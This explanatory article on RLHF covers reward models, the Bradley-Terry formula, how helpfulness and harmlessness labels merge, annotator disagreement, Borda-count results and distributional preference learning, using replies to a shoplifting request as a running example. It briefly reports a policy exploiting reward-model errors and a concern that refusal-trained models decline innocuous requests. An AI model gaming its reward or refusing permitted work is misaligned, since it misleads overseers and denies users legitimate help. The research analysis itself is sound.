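# Helpfulness and harmlessness in human preference labels: how mixed judgements affect training and what separating them changes

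## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice sensible. Annotators, who are paid to compare or rate responses, read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

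RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it drew much of the interest in how developers train models after the initial training on text. Lambert now describes it as one of several parts of that work. Instruction tuning uses examples to teach a model the question-and-answer format, and a newer form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Preference training covers much of what programs can't check, and safety was one of its early uses.

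### From choices to scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for a model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. For each prompt (the text a user sends), a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the training data yielded many more comparisons than prompts.

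The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number where it would otherwise predict the next word. To fit that number to the annotators' choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give it in its usual form. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

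P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability close to certainty. Training then minimises the log loss over all recorded comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(R(preferred) − R(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator does prefer A, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator prefers B, the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31, and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. Over many similar comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches how often annotators chose A. So if annotators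 prefer one type of response to another 73% of the time, the two types end up about one point apart.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding five points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of zero has no inherent meaning. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the answers their contractors had written. A reward model of this kind can rank two responses by how harmful they are, but no particular score marks where harm begins. Dai and colleagues added a cost model that scores harmfulness, with zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

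The formula also does not include the annotator's reasons. One annotator may reject response B because it is rude and another because it is wrong, but both judgements are recorded as A over B.

### From scores to a trained model

The language model in training is called the policy. Developers give it a prompt, it generates a response, and the reward model scores that response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators take no part in this stage, so their choices affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

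The score only approximates the annotators' preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose labels were not used in training, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time. A policy optimized hard enough for the score will find responses that score well without being better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one of the models and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

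To hold this in check, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = R(response) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over possible responses. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight β varies between projects. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 in their runs, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the score, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Dai and colleagues used 0.1, though the two projects' scores may not be on the same scale. The penalty only limits how far the policy moves. The labels determine the direction, so much depends on what annotators understood "better" to mean.

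### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The usual vocabulary for "better" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), also from Anthropic. They proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, choosing those words because they were simple and memorable. They expected these aims to conflict, either within one person's interests, as when a truthful answer hurts the feelings of the person who asked, or between people, as when someone wants help building a bomb to use against others. Bai and colleagues then turned helpfulness and harmlessness into training data by collecting separate comparisons for each, leaving annotators largely free to interpret both words.

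Here, helpfulness means how well a response does what the user asked, regardless of whether it should be done. Harmlessness means how far a response avoids causing or assisting harm. Both definitions follow *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Peking University. In its example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and a detailed, accurate procedure counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. Under the annotators' written guide, law and morality do not matter when judging helpfulness, and "what is important is to get the job done".

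This departs from the original usage. Askell and colleagues say a helpful assistant attempts the task "as long as this isn't harmful", so their definition of helpfulness already includes part of the harmlessness judgement. The definition is a reasonable description of how an assistant should behave, but it is less useful as a labelling instruction because it resolves conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness before anyone has recorded them.

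Harmlessness is harder to define than helpfulness. Ji and colleagues ask annotators to judge the question and answer together, against 14 categories of harm. The reply "I agree!" is harmful after an antisemitic remark, even though it is innocuous on its own, and a good answer can remove the risk from a dangerous question. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harmful also varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is asking and where. Ouyang and colleagues at one point asked their contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content.

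### Three replies to a shoplifter

One of the prompts in Ji and colleagues' paper asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model they started from, Alpaca-7B, answered with a plan that covered distracting the employees and an escape route. After training, it replied that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. Three possible replies to a request of this kind will serve as the running example:

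- The instructions: a full and workable account of how to shoplift.
- The flat refusal: a sentence declining to help, and nothing more.
- The guided reply: an answer that declines, explains the legal risk and points to lawful help, such as a food bank.

The instructions rank first on helpfulness because only they do what the user asked. The guided reply ranks second because it offers something a person short of food could use, and the flat refusal ranks last. On harmlessness, the guided reply ranks first, the flat refusal second and the instructions last. The annotator guide supports this order: it counts a bare refusal as safe, but ranks a response with more advice, facts and legal grounding as safer, and places every harmful response below every harmless one.

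In a conflict pair, one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless. Three responses make three pairs, and two of them are conflict pairs.

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and flat refusal | Instructions | Flat refusal | Yes |
| Instructions and guided reply | Instructions | Guided reply | Yes |
| Flat refusal and guided reply | Guided reply | Guided reply | No |

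The bottom row is the least certain. A strict annotator might call the flat refusal and the guided reply equally unhelpful, since neither explains how to steal. Which reply ranks as more harmless also depends on the guide. Bai and colleagues considered that simply declining might be the least harmful response, in which case the flat refusal would win on harmlessness and the bottom row would become a conflict pair too. They found the other reading more interesting, in which a model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They nicknamed such a model the "hostage negotiator". Whether two responses conflict therefore depends partly on how the developer defines the criteria.

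In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai and colleagues give a starker example of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicting. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses, and response B starts to explain. In conventional RLHF, the annotator gives one overall preference with both criteria in mind, which the accompanying slides show as A over B. With separate labels, the same pair gets two preferences, B over A for helpfulness and A over B for harmlessness.

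Ji and colleagues published BeaverTails, to their knowledge the first dataset to rank the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger of its two versions holds 361,903 response pairs, each with one preference label per quality. Such data remained scarce in 2024, when *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's dataset, listed BeaverTails as one of only two closely related open alternatives.

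### Where the criteria merge

Helpfulness and harmlessness can merge in three places between an annotator's first reading and the finished policy: the annotator's judgement, the dataset, and the reward score.

An annotator who gives a single overall label merges the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Faced with the shoplifting instructions and the flat refusal, the annotator has to decide which criterion matters more, and the label records only the outcome. That decision can reverse the label. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who faithfully applied both priorities could prefer the shoplifting instructions in one phase and the refusal in the other. A fixed priority makes annotators' labels more alike, but it does not recover the judgement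 on the lower-priority criterion. To get both judgements, the developer has to ask about each criterion separately, which for data already collected means going back to annotators.

A dataset can merge the criteria even if no annotator did. Pooled data combines comparisons made under different criteria into one training set, without marking which criterion applied to each. One annotator, judging helpfulness, prefers the instructions to the flat refusal, while another, judging harmlessness, prefers the refusal. Both judgements are correct under their own criterion, but they contradict each other in the pooled data. Bai and colleagues worked with data of this general type. Their base set held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and they trained reward models on the mixture. If somebody kept track of where each comparison came from, the developer can restore the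 missing marks or fit one reward model to each part, without asking annotators anything new.

The reward score is the last place where the two judgements can be merged, and merging is hardest to avoid there because the training algorithm needs a single number to optimize. Suppose two reward models score the instructions 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the guided reply 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the guided reply wins by 1.5 to 1. If harmlessness counts half as much, the instructions win by 2 to 1. Only the weight differs between the two cases, so more annotation cannot repair a badly chosen weight. The fix is a different rule for combining the scores, such as the one Dai and colleagues use, which adjusts the weight during training.

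These are different faults, and fixing one does not fix the others. Separate labels achieve little if a developer then pools them, and a developer who has only an overall label cannot split it later, however careful the record-keeping. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. When Ji and colleagues compared their method with training on composite rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the two approaches differed in the labels, the number of models fitted to them and the rule for combining the scores. The separate labels may have caused the better result, but that comparison alone cannot establish this.

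## Why annotators asked for one overall preference answer different questions

An annotator has to make several judgements to reach one overall label. Before comparing the shoplifting instructions with the flat refusal, the annotator has to guess what the user wants. The person asking may be a thief, a novelist, or a shop manager looking for weak spots. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that because their contractors had not written the prompts, a contractor's reading could differ from what the user meant. In the training data for their reward model, 7.9% of the prompts were tagged "ambiguous".

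The annotator then judges usefulness. The instructions do what the user asked, but an annotator who thinks they would fail in a real shop may rate them lower. The judgement of harm depends on how likely a reader is to act on the instructions and how much they add to common knowledge. If the two judgements conflict, the annotator trades them off by some private rule and then picks one response. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes a preference decision in much the same way. The annotator interprets the request, works out which broad principles apply, decides which takes priority in this case, and chooses.

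*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to decide which response is better "alignment discretion" and compares it with the discretion of a judge who weighs competing legal principles. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. The preferred reply depends on how the annotator ranks accuracy, referral to a doctor and sparing the user anxiety. Because the label leaves out the annotator's reasons, two annotators can give the same label while answering different questions.

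### A written rule for the trade-off

A developer can try to replace private rules with a written one. Ouyang and colleagues did this but, as the previous section noted, they deliberately reversed the priorities between training and evaluation. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they left that problem for later work. They expected the acceptable level of risk to differ between applications, and they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocuous requests. For the final evaluations, they chose the order that matched what they "really care about".

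Their published guidance for those evaluations leaves much to contractors' judgment. For most tasks, contractors should rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. The exception is when the other output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. The shoplifting instructions are much more helpful than a refusal but also far more harmful, so the exception does not apply and the refusal should rank higher. Closer cases depend on what a contractor counts as "much" and "slightly". The guidance includes a warning that these trade-offs can be hard, and ends with the advice to "use your best judgment".

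For borderline cases, contractors ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That test can conflict with the rest of the rule, since a contractor who imagines being the shoplifter would rather receive the instructions. The researchers also revised their instructions during the project, so labels from different months may follow different versions.

### Four causes of disagreement

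Dai and colleagues say that separate labels avoid "the crowdworkers' confusion about the tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness. The word "confusion" covers at least four situations that call for different remedies.

Annotators interpret unclear instructions in different ways. If the model responds to the shoplifting request by changing the subject, and the guide does not mention deflection, one annotator may treat the reply as harmless while another may object that it lets the request pass without comment. A guide that covered deflection would give both annotators the same rule to apply.

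Annotators can understand the guide, agree on which response is more useful and which is more harmful, and still prefer different responses overall because they weigh usefulness against harm differently. The developer can give them a common rule for this trade-off, or ask about usefulness and harm separately so that they don't need one.

Careless errors include misreading the prompt, overlooking a false statement and clicking on the wrong response. Training, spot checks and collecting several labels for each pair all reduce them.

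Careful annotators with a clear guide still disagree about harm. One may think that explaining how shops detect thieves is harmless general knowledge, while another may see it as help with a crime. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents such disagreement among mental health experts, who judged safety differently because they held different clinical philosophies. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, and averaging the experts' scores would not reconcile their views. Similarly, research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that raters' moral values and individual habits predicted their safety labels better than broad demographic categories did. When annotators disagree for such reasons, the developer has to decide whose judgement should count.

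Separate labels directly remove only one of the four causes, the need for a rule on how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators who judge only harm can still work from a vague guide, make mistakes or hold different moral views.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the causes of disagreement over safety labels into operational failures, where annotators misunderstand the task or make mistakes in doing it, ambiguous policy, and differences in values. Their list covers only judgements of safety and does not include trade-offs between helpfulness and harm. They also warn that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to tell apart. To clarify whether deflection is safe, a developer has to take a position on what counts as harm, and annotators who hold the opposite view will then disagree with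 the guide even though it is clear.

### What an agreement rate can hide

Developers usually check labels by measuring the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. They cannot tell from this rate why people disagree.

Suppose that on conflict pairs, 70% of annotators put safety first and 30% put helpfulness first, and that each applies the rule without error. Two annotators chosen at random agree if both put safety first or both put helpfulness first:

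0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%.

On all other pairs one response is plainly better, but each annotator picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%.

If half the pairs are conflict pairs, overall agreement is halfway between 58% and 82%, which is 70%.

A team whose members all follow the same trade-off rule but carelessly pick the wrong response about 18% of the time on every kind of pair would also have an agreement rate of about 70%. That team needs better quality control, which would do nothing about the divided team's conflict pairs because nobody is making a mistake on them.

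Having the same people label the same pairs again would help to tell the teams apart. On conflict pairs, members of the divided team would repeat their earlier choices every time, because each follows a stable rule, while members of the careless team would do so only about 70% of the time.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, makes a related distinction between systematic and random variation. A model can learn a systematic difference, such as one annotator's habit of putting safety first, but random slips have no pattern. The distinction also affects majority voting. When a developer collects three labels per pair and keeps the majority label, the share of correct labels in the careless team rises from about 82% to 91%. In the divided team, the share of conflict pairs labelled safety-first rises from 70% to 78%, and it approaches 100% with a large enough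 panel. The divided team's labels become more consistent only because the vote removes labels that follow the minority's rule.

The agreement rate also depends on the choice of prompts. If only a fifth of the pairs were conflict pairs, the divided team would agree 77% of the time, even if everyone judged the same way and just as carefully as before.

### What studies of real disagreements found

Researchers have examined annotators' disagreements to estimate how often each cause occurs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets built mainly from ordinary user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 response pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for overall helpfulness, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight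 difference, they found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. The table shows the share of each dataset's disagreements that fell into the categories most relevant here. One disagreement can have several causes, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
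|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| False statements or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses come closest to conflict pairs, but they account for few of the disagreements in either dataset. In one such pair, the user had asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other engaged with the idea. Under Ouyang and colleagues' written rule, a contractor's choice would depend on whether they saw the game as slightly or seriously harmful, so two contractors could both follow the rule and still disagree.

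In MultiPref, annotators disagreed four times as often when comparing two refusals as when comparing a refusal with an answer. The flat refusal and the guided reply in the shoplifting example are both refusals, but some annotators may find the longer one preachy and others the shorter one rude. The two datasets differ sharply on this kind of disagreement, probably because MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

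Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and underspecified prompts, and only a small share from annotator error. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The researchers developed their categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset and tested them on 50 more, inferring each cause by reading the responses. When three of them classified the same cases, their agreement was moderate, just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

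Choices between complying and refusing are uncommon in these samples, but they can be especially divisive. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses would split annotators and applied it to WildBench, a test set of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were underspecified.

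Buyl and colleagues looked for conflicts between principles in two preference datasets collected with safety in mind, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and one from Peking University. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles covering both helpfulness and harm. In 15–20% of pairs, some principles favoured one response while others favoured the other. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither response.

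When the principles agreed, annotators chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, but the percentages are not error rates, because the annotators had not worked from these 21 principles, GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and the principles count as agreeing even if one favours a response and the other 20 are neutral.

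Ouyang and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much disagreement over general requests could come from conflicts between helpfulness and harm. Only 6.9% of the training prompts for their reward model were tagged for sensitive content. If contractors had split evenly on every one of those prompts, that would account for about 3.5 percentage points of the overall disagreement rate, which was about 27%. Most of the disagreement must have come from something else, unless conflicts were also common on prompts without the tag.

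### Where researchers observed confusion and where they inferred it

Bai and colleagues report the clearest case of confused annotators. Their crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, and in the main dataset they also chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. In early trials, workers instead chose the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm. Some found this confusing, and the researchers say it often led to errors in the data, though they give no count. These workers were confused because their role in the conversation conflicted with the criterion for choosing. They were judging only harmfulness, so the episode shows that a badly designed task can cause labelling errors even when it has only one criterion.

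Oesterling and colleagues found signs of another misunderstanding in DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators rated the same 350 conversations. The task was to judge whether the model's response was safe. Some annotators consistently marked conversations as unsafe when the user had behaved harmfully, even if the model had responded safely. The researchers inferred the misunderstanding from the labels alone, by fitting simple rules to each annotator's choices and comparing them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. An annotator could have understood the task and still objected to a friendly reply in such a conversation.

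The same analysis revealed two gaps in the instructions. Some annotators marked a response as unsafe because it deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, and some objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled the examples of both kinds of response as safe, but Oesterling and colleagues thought the annotators who objected to deflection had a point.

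Low agreement is weaker evidence of confusion. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 examples and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues let the workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations. At the time of that selection, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's intuitions strongly influenced it.

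These workers judged helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks, so the 63% figure isn't evidence that overall labels confuse people. Loose definitions and careless errors may each have lowered agreement. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. That could happen if training on many labels averages out individual errors. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

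In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) proposes another explanation for low agreement. An annotator told to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. If annotators choose differently, the dataset becomes a mixture of answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Coyne writes that this "may partially explain" the low agreement many projects report, but does not test the idea and calls for empirical work on how instructions affect annotators.

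Ouyang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers and answered questions in a shared chat room, so contractors could learn whose standard applied. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed about 77% of the time, so the screening is unlikely to explain the result. Neither figure is directly comparable with Bai and colleagues' 63%, which measures agreement between workers and researchers on different prompts.

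Dai and colleagues' claim about confusion is also an inference. It is based on a difference in agreement rates between overall and separate labels, but annotators who understood the task and weighed helpfulness against harmlessness differently could produce the same difference.

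## What a single score can and cannot learn from mixed labels

Neither pooled data nor overall labels record why an annotator preferred a response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, their mood or, most relevant here, the criterion they applied, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

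In the formal model, a response a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The shoplifting instructions have a high utility when z is helpfulness and a low one when z is harmlessness. The reward model gives them a single score, so training must somehow combine the two utilities.

### How training combines the labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here the Borda count is a response's average chance of beating the other candidates. If p(a, b) is the share of judgements that favour a over b, with all criteria mixed together, then

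Borda(a) = the average of p(a, b) over the other candidates b,

R(a) > R(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b).

(The original definition also counts a tie between each response and itself, which changes the values but not the order.)

The proof starts from the end of training, when no change to any single score would reduce the loss. At that point, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every other response, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of this argument and traces the equality to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

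The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed set of candidates. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, limited only by a small optional penalty on large scores (a regulariser) that guarantees a solution exists.

Suppose 60% of judgements are based on helpfulness, which ranks the three replies to the shoplifter, from best to worst, as instructions, guided reply, flat refusal. The other 40% are based on harmlessness, which ranks them as guided reply, flat refusal, instructions. The table shows how often each reply wins.

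| Response | Against instructions | Against guided reply | Against flat refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guided reply | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Flat refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The guided reply gets the highest score, even though annotators prefer the instructions to it in 60% of judgements. Without a regulariser, and with the refusal set at 0, the instructions score about 1.24 and the guided reply about 1.55. These scores match each reply's average win rate, but they lead the reward model to predict that annotators will choose the guided reply over the instructions 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

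A developer worried about shoplifting might be content with this result, but it depends on which replies are compared. If the comparison also includes two weaker sets of harmful instructions, say with steps missing, the helpfulness group ranks them between the full instructions and the guided reply, and the harmlessness group ranks them between the refusal and the full instructions. The full instructions still beat every other reply 60% of the time, so their average stays at 0.6. The guided reply beats each of the new replies only 40% of the time, so its average falls to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.55. The full instructions now come first, though no annotator has changed their mind.

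Adding more refusals would have had the opposite effect, because the guided reply would beat each of them every time. The candidates usually come from a language model, so the ranking depends partly on which responses the model tends to produce. Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when some responses appear more often than others, provided the average gives more weight to the common ones. They point out that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and these near-duplicates can shift the scores of other responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but a developer then has to decide what counts as resemblance.

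Many projects take a majority vote on each pair before training to clean up noisy labels. This also changes the rule, because the reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in the vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the original three-way example, the instructions beat both rivals by 60 to 40, so majority voting would reverse the outcome and put them first without any extra candidates.

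### What the labels no longer contain

Comparisons do not record how much better the winner was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can make the response with the highest average utility impossible to identify, however many labels a developer collects. Their argument needs only two responses. Suppose half the judgements favour the instructions over the guided reply and half favour the reverse. In one version of the story, the instructions are 3 points better on helpfulness and 1 point worse on harmlessness, for an average advantage of 1. In another they are 1 point better and 3 points worse, for an average disadvantage of 1. Both versions produce the same 50–50 split, so any algorithm that sees only the comparisons must give the same answer to both, and one of the answers will be wrong. (Measuring help and harm in the same points is already a value judgement, which no labelling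 scheme can avoid.)

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average utility can be lost this way. In their model, people choose somewhat randomly, and a parameter β describes how closely their choices follow their utilities. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/β of the best possible average utility when β is large. Borda can guarantee no more than about 1/β. If the policy must also stay close to its starting model, as in ordinary RLHF, the worst-case loss has no limit when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

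A single score also loses the criterion behind each judgement. A 60–40 split on one pair could come from a conflict between two criteria or from a close call on one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under some assumptions about people's preferences. The developer would have to keep each annotator's answers together, but pooling usually discards that link.

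A more capable reward model does not solve the problem by itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. The first arises when the model treats different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents responses in more detail. The second arises when no set of scores can fit all the comparisons, and it tends to grow with that detail, because distinguishing more responses exposes more contradictory judgements about them. On ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

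A reward model can also depart from the Borda result when the scoring functions it can represent are limited. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right order. The Borda theorem therefore describes the target of the training objective, and an actual reward model may fall short of it.

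### An incentive to misreport

Under Borda's rule, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting dishonestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that annotators can do the same with reward models. In the three-way example, the guided reply averages 0.7 and the instructions average 0.6. The helpfulness group already prefers the instructions in every comparison, so its members cannot raise the instructions' average. They can lower the guided reply's average by claiming to prefer the flat refusal to it. If all of them do so, the guided reply drops to 0.4, the refusal rises to 0.5 and the instructions win. Slightly more than a third of the group is enough to change the result. The false labels are all on the one pair where helpfulness and harmlessness agree, so a developer who checked only pairs where they conflict would miss them.

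Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for one existing method designed to combine diverse preferences, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Without further assumptions, a method that gives none of its k annotators a reason to lie also has a weak guarantee, at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility.

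*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which annotators gain nothing by lying. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of fixed features, that annotators label without error and that training and use involve the same mix of comparisons. It also assumes that the deployed model chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Under these conditions, pooled training has the same average effect as letting a randomly chosen annotator settle each question. The shoplifting example fits this result because the false labels leave the instructions' average at 0.6 and only move wins from the guided reply to the refusal, which the liars like less. The liars gain only if training pushes the policy towards the single highest-scoring response,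 as reinforcement learning tends to do.

Paid annotators may not care enough about the finished model to act on these incentives, and a strategic annotator would need some idea of how the others were voting.

### When mixing does no damage

Mixing is harmless if the hidden context affects all responses in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context adds independent random variation to each response, drawn from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Passing moods and small errors of judgement might come close to this, but a change of criterion does not, because it moves the instructions from first place to last and the guided reply by only one place.

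If helpfulness and harmlessness rank all the candidates in the same order, a single score can represent both. That should hold for many ordinary requests, where no response is harmful and the better answer is better however labellers interpret "better". Even when the two rankings conflict, a single score sometimes still puts the majority's favourite first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that if the pooled win rates fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the highest-scoring response is also the one that beats every other by majority.

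The prompt may also reveal which criterion an annotator used. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, they found that most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Even though the labels were pooled, the prompt indicated which criterion the annotator had probably used, and the reward model scored the responses accordingly.

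### Predicting a spread of scores

For data where the criterion really is hidden, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL). The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, to reflect how its utility varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

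P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

Simple wins and losses can reveal a spread. In the shoplifting example, the instructions win 60% of the time against both the guided reply and the refusal, although the guided reply always beats the refusal. Single scores cannot reproduce that pattern, but a very wide curve for the instructions can, because the gap between the other two responses then has little effect on how often the instructions win. More data of the same kind would not narrow the curve, since its width reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of labels.

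A developer can then penalise responses with a wide spread by ranking responses on a low point of the curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the value that a response's utility exceeds 99% of the time, which for a bell curve is about μ − 2.33σ. If the instructions had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score −1.33. A guided reply with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would score 0.10 and rank higher. The same penalty would also lower the score of a needless refusal, which is harmless but useless.

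To test DPL, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, as a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons. Because the prompts revealed whether responses had been judged for helpfulness or harmlessness, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The results therefore come from a mixture that was deliberately made harder than the published dataset and includes many machine-made labels.

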